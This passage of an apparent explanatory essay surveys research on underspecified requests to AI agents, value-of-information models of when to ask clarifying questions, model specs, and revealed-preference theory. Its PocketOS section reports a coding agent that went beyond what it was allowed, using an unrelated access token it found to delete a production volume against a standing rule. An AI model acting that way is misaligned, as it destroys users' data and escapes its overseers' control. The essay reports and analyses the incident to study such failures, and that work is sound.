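In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first looked at what people leave out. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent, and found 176 cases in which the final version of a question contained information missing from the first. The first version most often lacked scope, such as a place or population (45 per cent), followed by precise terminology (37 per cent) and preferences about the answer (33 per cent). They then used a language model to remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing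 benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the results.

The study tested GPT-5.4 with search tools, from 2026, and two small models trained for this work, DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR. Another model scored each answer on how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. On one of the benchmarks, DR Tulu's average fell from 0.79 to 0.62 when the scope was removed, to 0.57 without the precise terms, and to 0.29 without any of the details. Removing preferences had a smaller effect. Across agents and benchmarks, removing all the details lowered scores by 26 to 65 per cent. However, for the two agents that cited their sources, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly.

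One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil removal. When Wen and colleagues deleted the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood, and its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. The answer was still about bleeding and drew on real studies, so a doctor who had forgotten to mention tonsils might not see at once that it was about other patients. Some omissions did no harm. For example, an answer about a skin-disease drug kept a perfect score when the question no longer mentioned the disease's severity, because the agent discussed severe cases anyway.

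The agents' search queries suggest where they got the details they filled in. Wen and colleagues checked whether each word came from the user's question, an earlier query, a retrieved document or none of these. When the question was vaguer, fewer words came from the user and more had no visible source, which suggests that the agents relied more on associations learned in training. They also retrieved more new documents but did not use them more in later searches. In most runs, the agent gave no sign of noticing a gap. In three of the four conditions, performance dropped more when agents stated an assumption and carried on than when they gave no sign of noticing a gap, perhaps because they stated assumptions mainly when the question was hardest to interpret.

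### What went wrong at PocketOS

Outside a test, it can be hard to tell whether a missing detail caused a failure. Ji and colleagues attribute the deletion at PocketOS to the instruction, but the company's founder gives a more complicated account.

Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post from April 2026, that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds. Abdelwahab reproduces the same deletion command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog.

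Crane's post does not quote the original instruction, but it presumably left open what to do about a credential mismatch, and the agent filled that gap with a deletion. When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect staging only. This is weak evidence, because a model's explanation of its own past action can be wrong. If the explanation is true, adding "work only in staging" to the request would have changed nothing, because the agent thought it was complying. The agent also acknowledged that "you never asked me to delete anything" and quoted a standing rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. The rule mentioned only commands for git, a tool that tracks changes to code, but its broader purpose was clear.

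The other causes had nothing to do with the request. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. Railway told sungkhum in a thread on its forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that deletions through its website already had a grace period but the route the agent used did not. It has since added a two-day delay to that route. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that Railway also recovered the data. By then, car-rental firms had spent a Saturday meeting customers whose bookings they could not find. A narrower token or a delay on deletion would have prevented most of the harm, however the agent read the instruction.

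### Details the agent can look up

By its own account, the agent at PocketOS had not checked whether the staging environment shared the volume with the live system. That was a fact about the computer system, so the agent could have checked it instead of guessing.

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies gaps of this kind. In one example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. An agent that places the order without checking the cart will buy those too. The request doesn't mention them, but the agent can find them just by opening the cart.

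Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, in each of two simulated settings. In AppWorld, which imitates everyday apps, an agent told to delete a payment card from every app might delete it from one and assume that no other app stored it. The agent had never obtained the information it needed in 11 of the AppWorld runs, and in another 10 it already had the information but acted against it. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the counts were 8 and 20. An agent therefore has to look up what it needs and also use what it found many steps later.

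The ACCORD method pauses the agent before any action that changes something. A second agent reviews the proposed action, retrieves relevant facts from earlier in the run, and looks up anything missing with read-only commands. It then either approves the action or sends it back with the conflicting evidence. On the harder AppWorld tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 42.0 to 62.6 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 73.4 to 84.2 per cent.

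The timing of the check seems to matter. Telling the agent to explore everything at the start, with no other change, slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's score on the easier tasks, from 63.7 to 61.9 per cent. At that point the agent doesn't know which facts a later action will depend on, and it may lose track of them before it acts. Having the model criticise its own proposed actions, without checking any facts, also lowered scores. The full method uses more computation because every change requires more reading and reasoning.

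The designer's agent could use the same approach to find that a current job loads a font from the 2022 folder, or that the backup stopped running in March. It could not find out whether the designer still likes the drafts for a rejected logo unless the designer had written that down. The agent has to ask about such details or rely on what people usually want.

### The limits of deleting details on purpose

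Experiments that delete details from requests don't measure how often missing details cause failures in ordinary use, because the researchers choose how many to delete. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 170 failed runs from existing systems and benchmarks and labels the root cause of each, meaning the first mistake from which the agent never recovered. A lack of information about what the user wanted was the root cause in a third of 39 failures on simulated shop-service tasks, where the agent ran on GPT-4o, and in 19 per cent of 42 failures by a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services. It was the root cause in none of the other 89 failures, most of which involved web searches, files or software development, and in about 12 per cent overall. This figure covers only failed runs, and benchmark questions are probably more complete than the requests people type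 at work.

Gaps created for a test also differ from those in real requests. People tend to leave out what they expect the listener to know. If the designer has just been discussing one folder with the agent, "the old one" may be clear. UnderSpecBench produced its vague phrases by mechanical substitution, so no speaker chose "the old one" thinking it would be enough, and the agent cannot work out what it means by reasoning about why the speaker used those words. The benchmark therefore probably understates how well the agents would do with real colleagues. Omissions of conditions that people have never thought about are harder to reproduce, because a researcher can only delete a condition that somebody has written down.

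The researchers also decide what counts as a correct answer in each test. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring allows only one intended action per task and may reject a defensible alternative. Yang and colleagues counted a requirement even when only one of their three annotators considered it important. Someone who asked about tranexamic acid without mentioning tonsils might want to know about bleeding in general, and then the lower-scoring answer would be better.

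The conversations that Wen and colleagues collected come closest to real omissions, but only three people took part, and they wrote their fuller questions after reading the agent's answer to the first one. They may have had some of the added details in mind from the start, and may have thought of others only after reading the answer. The first question did not omit those later details, because the person did not yet want anything that specific.

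## When an AI system should ask before acting

Whether an agent should ask before acting depends on how much the answer would improve what it does and how much delay and effort asking would cause. For example, only the designer knows whether the drafts for a rejected logo still matter. They can answer in seconds if they are at their desk, but if they are in a meeting, the agent waits an hour, and the drive may still be full when the next project arrives. An agent that asked about every folder would be slower than the designer doing the job by hand.

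### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues formalized this problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In what researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. If deleting a contract lowers the designer's reward by 20, it lowers the agent's by 20 too, although the agent may not know this when it deletes the contract.

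*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game to conversations. The adapted game has the states, actions and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process, but each state also includes the conversation so far, and both players' actions include messages. It also has a set of possible goals and a prior over them. The reward depends on the true goal and is reduced when the person has to read questions, write answers or put up with wrong actions.

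If an agent is uncertain of the reward function and doesn't ask, it has to choose the action with the best average reward across the goals it considers possible, and that action may be bad for the true goal. The person's answer lets it choose an action that suits the true goal better. Because the agent and the person share a reward, the agent gains whatever the person gains, so it has a reason to ask even without a separate rule telling it to consult people. An agent that was certain of the reward function would have no reason to ask, because no answer could change what it did.

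This conclusion assumes that the person knows their own goal, that their answers depend on it in a way the agent can model, and that the agent considers the true goal possible. If the agent rules out the true goal, it may be confident of a wrong one and never ask. Once researchers assume how a person with each goal would behave, the game becomes a decision problem for the agent alone. This is called a partially observable Markov decision process because part of the state (the goal) is hidden. The solution is the best way to help the assumed person, who may differ from the real one.

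### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. It equals the average, across the possible answers, of the value of the best action given each answer, minus the value of the best action available now.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the designer wanting the old files deleted and 0.3 to the designer wanting them archived. The right action has a value of 10, and either mistake has a value of −20. Deleting is the better guess, but its average value is only 1. With a perfect answer from the designer, the agent would always choose the right action and get 10. The answer therefore adds 9, and asking is worthwhile if the resulting delay and interruption take away less than that.

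Now suppose the designer can restore deleted files from a bin, so that a wrong action costs only 1:

| | Wrong action costs 20 | Wrong action costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the likelier reading | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7 |
| Acting after a perfect answer | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the answer | 9 | 3.3 |

The agent is equally uncertain in both cases, but the answer is worth 9 in the first and only 3.3 in the second. Each value is the chance of guessing wrong, 0.3, multiplied by the difference in value between the right action and the wrong one, which is 30 in the first case and 11 in the second. If interrupting the designer's meeting to ask counts as a loss of 5, the agent should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second.

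A safe option also lowers the value of asking. If compressing the files in place were worth 6 whatever the designer wanted, the agent could get 6 without asking. A perfect answer would then add only 4, even when a wrong deletion loses 20.

Many methods for deciding when to ask measure only how much an answer would reduce uncertainty, which researchers call information gain. In the example, a perfect answer removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty in both cases, so a rule based on information gain treats them alike. Such a rule can even favour a useless question. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers may reveal a lot about them but can't help the agent choose a flight, whereas asking when they have to arrive might settle the choice.

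An answer that takes no time or effort to get can't make an ideal decision-maker's results worse on average, because the decision-maker could ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this for their method, provided the same actions are available before and after the question. Real agents are not ideal, and Huang and colleagues point out that an agent that misuses an answer can do worse than if it had never asked.

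### Estimating the value of a question

The agent in the example knew the possible goals, their probabilities and the value of every action, but an agent working from an ordinary request knows none of these. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a method called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), in which a language model estimates all three each time the agent has to decide.

The model first lists, in plain words, a handful of things the person might want and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The agent uses these scores as probabilities. The model then proposes one or more actions and rates how well each would serve every goal on the list. The value of taking an action now is its average rating, weighted by the probabilities, minus a penalty for taking it.

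REVOIR estimates the value of a question by simulating asking it. It picks a goal from the list according to the probabilities, has the model write the answer that a person with that goal would give, updates the probabilities, and calculates how good the best action would then be. It averages the results over simulated answers and subtracts a penalty for making the person read the question and reply. The agent asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting, and it repeats the calculation after each reply.

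REVOIR also allows for people who correct a mistake without being asked. Suppose a wrong action reduces the payoff by 1, the designer's correction subtracts another 0.5, and the agent can then do the right thing for the full 10. If the agent deletes at once, it gets 10 with probability 0.7 and 8.5 with probability 0.3, or 9.55 on average. If a question reduces the payoff by 1, asking first gives 9, so the agent should act and let the designer object. The agent would have asked under the earlier calculation, which put the value of an answer at 3.3 on the assumption that the agent had only one chance.

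Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk and their drink served first but hasn't mentioned either. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, and measured the share of the person's preferences that the finished meal satisfied. Given examples of people's preferences to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 59 per cent of preferences for the people in those examples and 56 per cent for new people. A model trained specifically to ask questions in these tasks satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions.

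REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. That advantage probably came from the examples, because without them REVOIR only matched that agent, at about 50 per cent. But it asked one-eleventh as many questions, which may be the more useful result for someone in the middle of a task.

A second test used ambiguous factual questions. Methods that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty were almost as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many. When the simulated person could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the only method that cut the total number of clarifying questions and corrections.

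More reasoning does not necessarily lead a model to ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide for itself whether to ask, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level it asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved only a little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers think that the models spend the extra reasoning on composing a better answer instead of considering whether they need more information. This would be a serious problem for designers, since an agent could reason at length about how to delete a folder without checking that it is the right one.

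REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only because of the follow-up it makes possible. In the household tests, it also had to ask all its questions before starting, although an agent often discovers partway through a task what it needs to ask.

### When in a task to ask

An agent that discovers a gap halfway through has already acted on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a study from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, measured how much an answer loses by coming late. They reason that an answer can't improve work the agent has already committed to:

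value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work already committed)

An answer about a missing detail can help only with actions that depend on that detail and that the agent hasn't yet taken. If the designer wanted the files archived and the agent has permanently deleted half of them, the answer is worth at most half of what it was worth at the start. The agent can wait to ask which archive disk to use, because that matters only once copying begins.

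The researchers took 84 tasks with a detail removed and had four models carry them out in more than 6,000 runs, though one model attempted only some of the tasks. They switched off the agents' ability to ask. Instead, they supplied the missing detail at a chosen point, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned...". They set these points as percentages of the number of steps the same model needed when it had the full request. The numbers below are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for tasks that involve calling software tools and for repairs to computer code:

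| When the detail arrived | Missing goal, tool tasks | Missing data source, tool tasks | Missing goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal 10 per cent of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30 per cent most of the benefit was gone. These tasks took only 6 to 20 steps and usually had one correct approach, so a wrong start used up much of the run. Information about the data source was less valuable at the start but lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents can find some of it by exploring.

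In code repair, late information about the goal was still much better than none, which contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never asked. The clearest support for that claim is the fall to 0.25 in the tool tasks when agents learned the data source 90 per cent of the way through. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 pairings of a task with a model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. A third set of tasks, set in a simulated office, was so hard that timing made little visible difference.

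Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office tasks in which agents built on three models from late 2025 could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43 and 50 per cent of the way through, respectively. In the tool tasks, that would be far too late to ask about a missing goal.

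GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Claude but succeeded in only 3 per cent of sessions, compared with Claude's 11 per cent. The researchers suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number. Their examples don't fit this very well, because they describe GPT-5.2's questions as specific and Claude's as broader. Other differences between the models could explain the gap in success rates.

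### Training models to ask

REVOIR leaves the language model unchanged and adds a calculation around it. Other researchers train the model itself, which requires a way to score its questions.

Huang and colleagues, who developed CLEAT, score a question by its effect on the agent's results. During training, they continue a conversation several times from the same point, sometimes making the agent ask a particular question and sometimes letting it choose what to do next. The difference in average results between the two is the value of that question for that agent. A small separate model learns to predict this difference, and the agent learns from the same runs. This value changes as the agent gets better at using answers or at managing without them, so the researchers keep measuring it. When they stopped updating the predictions early in training, scores fell by 1 to 7 percentage points.

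With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. Its largest gain was in simulated travel planning, where it scored 64 per cent against 50 per cent for the best alternative. The researchers also tried guiding the training by information gain instead of measured value. This did worse in all six settings they compared, and in two it did worse than no guidance.

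*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) separates the decision to ask from the choice of question. Its method, CIGAsk, gives the model a bonus for asking when a query is ambiguous, and an equal penalty for answering an ambiguous query without asking or for asking about a clear one. A second reward measures how much the person's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer.

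On questions about financial tables, the larger CIGAsk model asked for clarification on about 87 per cent of the ambiguous queries and 26 per cent of the clear ones. Before this training, the same model, when prompted to choose whether to ask, did so on about 33 per cent of the ambiguous queries and 41 per cent of the clear ones. CIGAsk was a large improvement, but only about 16 per cent of the queries in that collection are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly six in ten of its requests for clarification would concern queries that were already clear.

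Rewarding an AI system for reducing its uncertainty can still work reasonably well. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions that made the person's true goal seem more probable. Adding this model to five agents raised their success rate by 3.7 per cent on average and added only 0.3 steps. In these simulated shop and airline tasks, the stated goal consisted largely of details the agent needed to finish the job, so learning about the goal was nearly the same as making a better decision.

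### What developers want their models to do

Companies that build these models also publish rules for interpreting requests. OpenAI (2025) gave an example very close to the designer's in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI wrote, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. In March 2026, OpenAI added in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects.

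OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent the first of its five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models now taking more consequential actions and needing good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using earlier conversations and memories as evidence of what a person intends. If the designer told the agent last month that they never reopen a paid job, the agent should take that into account today.

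The commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's revised guidance for its models. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings if it can. It should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. OpenAI also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision they have already made.

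The same rule would apply when the designer wants to delete the drafts because they believe a backup is still running, when it stopped in March. The agent should tell the designer that the backup has stopped and let them decide, instead of deleting the drafts without comment or quietly keeping them.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for them. Its guidance on helpfulness distinguishes a person's immediate desires, the specific outcomes they are asking for, from their final goals, the deeper objectives behind the request. The designer's immediate desire is a drive without the old files, and their final goal may be to start the next job tonight.

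These rules tell a model what to consider, but the model still has to judge whether a question is worth the interruption. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations already point to the answer, so the examples teach little about hard cases. The rules also don't show how models actually behave. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec "a north star". 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, notes that OpenAI acknowledged current models do not yet fully reflect the October version.

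### When the answer is less than perfect

In the worked example, the designer's answer was always right. Suppose it is right only 80 per cent of the time, and a wrong action still loses 20. Following the answer is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so asking adds 3 instead of 9. If the answer is right only 70 per cent of the time, following it is worth 1, the same as acting on the agent's own guess. Asking then adds nothing, and if it has any drawback, the agent does better to act without asking.

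People can give unreliable answers to simple questions because each question takes attention. A designer who has to approve forty deletions in a morning may start approving them without reading, and the agent would be wrong to treat each approval as informed consent. A single question about a whole category, such as whether to keep everything a client has signed, takes far less attention than a question about each file. Questions are also more disruptive at some times than others, and an agent may not be able to tell when. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the penalty for asking a question, but most people have never thought about how many files they would risk to avoid an interruption.

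The experiments probably make asking look more useful than it would be in practice, because the user is nearly always a language model that has been given the correct goal. In the CIGAsk study, GPT-4o played a person who knew exactly what they meant. In the PwC sessions, the simulated user replied with the detail that the researchers had removed. Deng and colleagues found they needed a strict simulated user during training, because if it revealed the goal in response to a vague question, the model could earn its reward without learning to ask good questions.

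Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR still did well when the simulated user paid little attention. Both checks concern people who have a definite goal, and the researchers describe tests with real users as an important next step.

If the agent asks a real designer how long to keep the invoices, the designer might never have considered it, might need to ask an accountant, or might say "a year" just to get back to work. A differently worded question might also get a different reply. The agent could instead move the invoices to the archive disk and tell the designer where they are. This does little harm if it turns out to be wrong, and the designer can decide how long to keep them the next time they need one.

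## What consistent choices reveal about preferences

An agent that can't get a useful answer from the designer can still look at the designer's past choices. Economists have studied what such choices show since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that started from what people buy. Earlier theories started from utility, which first meant the pleasure a person gets from something and later a number that ranks their options. Samuelson wanted to explain the same purchases while "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". His idea, which he called revealed preference from 1948, is that buying x when you could have afforded y is evidence that you prefer x to y.

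What a choice shows about a person's preferences depends on what else they could have chosen. If the designer buys a second-hand laptop because they can't afford a new one, the purchase doesn't show which of the two they would rather own.

### The weak axiom

Suppose the agent does the designer's food shopping and has two old receipts. Each basket lists kilos of rice and then kilos of lentils, and the prices per kilo are in the same order:

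| Week | Prices | Basket bought | Cost of that basket | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 | 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 |

In week 1 the designer could have afforded (2, 1) but bought (1, 2), so they seem to prefer (1, 2). In week 2 they did the reverse. Samuelson's weak axiom rules this out. If p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p, and x¹ and x² are different baskets, the axiom is:

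if p¹·x¹ ≥ p¹·x², then p²·x² < p²·x¹

If a person's choices are consistent and they buy the first basket when they could have afforded the second, they will buy the second only when the first is too expensive. Here the person spent 5 on the first basket when the second cost 4, but also spent 5 on the second when the first cost 4, so their choices are inconsistent.

Each week the designer bought more of whichever food was more expensive. Swapping the two baskets would have given them the same food over the two weeks for 8 instead of 10. This looks like a mistake, but a friend who hates rice may have been staying in week 1. The axiom assumes that the designer ranked the baskets the same way in both weeks.

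Some inconsistencies appear only when three or more purchases are compared. Suppose the designer has 3 to spend each day and buys a kilo of one food:

| Day | Rice | Lentils | Pasta | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 2 | 4 | Rice |
| Tuesday | 4 | 3 | 2 | Lentils |
| Wednesday | 2 | 4 | 3 | Pasta |

No two days' choices contradict each other. For example, the designer chose rice over lentils on Monday, and on Tuesday they could not afford a kilo of rice. But together, the three days' choices rank rice above lentils, lentils above pasta, and pasta above rice.

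### Afriat's theorem

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines the generalised axiom of revealed preference using two relations. A purchase is revealed preferred to any basket that cost no more at the time, and strictly revealed preferred to any basket that cost less. The axiom forbids any chain of purchases, however long, in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

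Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with every good will satisfy the axiom, because a loop would require some basket to have more utility than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse. For any finite list of purchases xᵗ at positive prices pᵗ, these statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
- There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
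- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function U fits the purchases, meaning that U(xᵗ) ≥ U(y) for every basket y with pᵗ·y ≤ pᵗ·xᵗ.

"Continuous" means that utility never jumps, and "strictly increasing" means that more of any good is better. "Concave" means that a mixture of two baskets is worth at least the same mixture of their utilities. In the inequalities, uᵗ is the utility of the basket bought on occasion t, and λᵗ is roughly what a little extra spending would have been worth then. A computer can find these numbers easily, and they give a utility function directly:

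U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ)

For example, suppose the designer had bought (3, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 3) at prices (2, 1). Each basket cost 5 when they bought it, and the other would have cost 7, so there is no loop. If both u's are 0 and both λ's are 1, each inequality becomes 0 ≤ 2. The utility of a basket is then the smaller of (rice + 2 × lentils − 5) and (2 × rice + lentils − 5). Both purchases have a utility of 0, and no basket the designer could have afforded in either week has a higher one.

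However, raising u¹ to 1 also satisfies the inequalities, and then the first basket has more utility than the second. Raising u² instead reverses the order. Both receipts fit either order, so the agent can't infer from them which basket the designer prefers.

The requirement that more is better is needed because a utility function that gives every basket the same number would otherwise fit any purchases. It can be weakened to the assumption that every basket has a better one very close to it. No list of receipts could show that the designer's utility isn't concave, because purchases that fit some preferences meeting this weaker assumption also fit a concave utility function.

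### Fitting the choices

Afriat's theorem proves that some utility function fits the choices, but not that the person used that function or benefits from what it ranks highly. Samuelson made a similar point about physics in his 1970 Nobel lecture. Physicists find it useful to say that a ball rolls down a slope "as if" to minimise a certain quantity, although nobody thinks the ball is trying to do so.

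Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who has a clear idea of what would make them happy but always chooses the option that makes them least happy, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. This person's choices are consistent, so an economist could find a preference ranking that fits them all, but that ranking would be the exact opposite of what the person desires.

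In a less extreme example, someone choosing between two job applications takes the file on top without reading either. An observer sees them pick candidate A and wrongly concludes that they think A is the better candidate. An agent could make the same mistake if the designer always opened the first folder on the screen. It might conclude that the designer cares most about clients whose names begin with A.

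Even when people choose exactly as they mean to, they may not be choosing for their own benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people also act on their concern for others, their views about justice and their commitments to traditions. If the designer gives a charity a free logo, that choice reveals something the designer wants, but it doesn't show that the designer is better off.

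### The last apple

Neither consistency nor inconsistency in a person's choices proves whether they chose well. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, gives the example of a dinner guest who would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the basket. If there had been two, the guest would have taken one.

The guest's choices violate the weak axiom, which also covers choices from menus. The guest takes an apple rather than nothing when there is a second apple, but takes nothing when that same apple is the only one. This also violates a weaker condition, that someone's pick from a menu should stay the same when options they rejected are removed. But most people would see nothing wrong with the guest's behaviour, because taking an apple means something different when it is the last one.

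Sen has other examples of choices that depend on the menu. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Someone else fasts when there is plenty to eat, but eats what little there is when food is short, because going without would no longer be their own decision. Sen concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused", because an observer has to refer to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms, to judge whether they are consistent. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (1995), Sen accepts that there are still practical reasons to use consistency conditions, but maintains that nobody can justify or properly interpret them without referring to something external.

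### Describing the options again

The usual reply is that Sen has described the options too coarsely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different outcomes, and a guest who ranks one of two apples first, nothing second and the last apple third is consistent. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, treat the tea invitation similarly. The guest prefers tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with cocaine. The guest can't tell which kind of house it is from the first invitation, but can from the second.

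It often helps an agent to redescribe the behaviour it sees. Suppose the designer deletes a drawing when there are two copies but keeps it when there is only one. If the agent records this as "deletes drawings", the designer will seem inconsistent. Recording it as "deletes spare copies" makes the choices consistent with each other, and the agent is then less likely to delete the only copy of something.

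However, redescription can protect the theory from any evidence. If rice in week 1 and rice in week 2 count as different goods, the designer's two receipts no longer conflict, but they also can't help the agent predict what the designer will buy in week 3. Someone has to decide which differences matter to the designer, and the choices alone can't settle that. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, call redescription a defensive strategy and examine its use against well-known puzzles about choices between gambles. I think redescription succeeds against the apple example, but it does so by bringing in the guest's manners, the kind of outside information Sen said an observer would need.

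Bossert and Suzumura leave the description of the apples unchanged and add the norm to the theory. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu, and require only that a person's choice be at least as good as everything the norm permits. The norm forbids taking the last apple, so an observer can't infer from a refusal whether the guest likes apples. If the guest takes one of two apples, the observer can still infer that the guest likes an apple at least as much as nothing. This approach has a similar weakness, because an observer who can invent norms freely could explain any behaviour by saying that a norm forbade everything the person didn't choose.

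Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, argues that some of the puzzles disappear when the menus themselves are treated as options. The person who fasts wants to go without food voluntarily, so they would choose a situation with plenty of food over one with little. Their choices between situations are consistent, even though their choices between meals are not. Baccelli therefore doubts Sen's claim that every consistency condition has exceptions, but agrees that such conditions make sense only with some assumption about what the person wants.

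Choices that break the axioms can also reveal how someone decides. In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a traveller first rules out any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another on the list, then chooses among the rest by a more complicated rule. They might pick hotel C from A and C, but pick A when B is added to the list, because B rules out C. No single ranking fits both choices. But an observer who knows that the traveller decides in two steps can work out which hotels rule out which after seeing enough choices.

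### Beliefs and preferences

The tea invitation also shows that people's choices can change because they have learned something. Baccelli points out that the order of the invitations matters. If the guest hears about the cocaine first, they will probably decline a later invitation to tea alone, since they now know what kind of house it is. Their belief about the house has changed, but they still rank the possible evenings the same way.

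Someone who drinks poison believing it is water reveals a desire for water, not a taste for poison. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes two diners who both go to the restaurant Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is closed. It would be a mistake to conclude from their identical choices that they have the same preference.

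Suppose the space freed by deleting some drafts is worth 1 to the designer, and losing the drafts for good would cost them L. If they believe there is a backup with probability b, deleting is worth it when:

(1 − b) × L < 1

A designer who is 99 per cent sure the drafts are backed up will delete them if L, their worth relative to the space they take up, is below 100. One who is 50 per cent sure will delete them only if L is below 2. An agent that sees the deletion but doesn't know what the designer believed can't tell whether the drafts were nearly worthless or worth almost a hundred times the space. It could infer an upper limit on L if it knew b, the designer's confidence in the backup, or a lower limit on b if it knew L.

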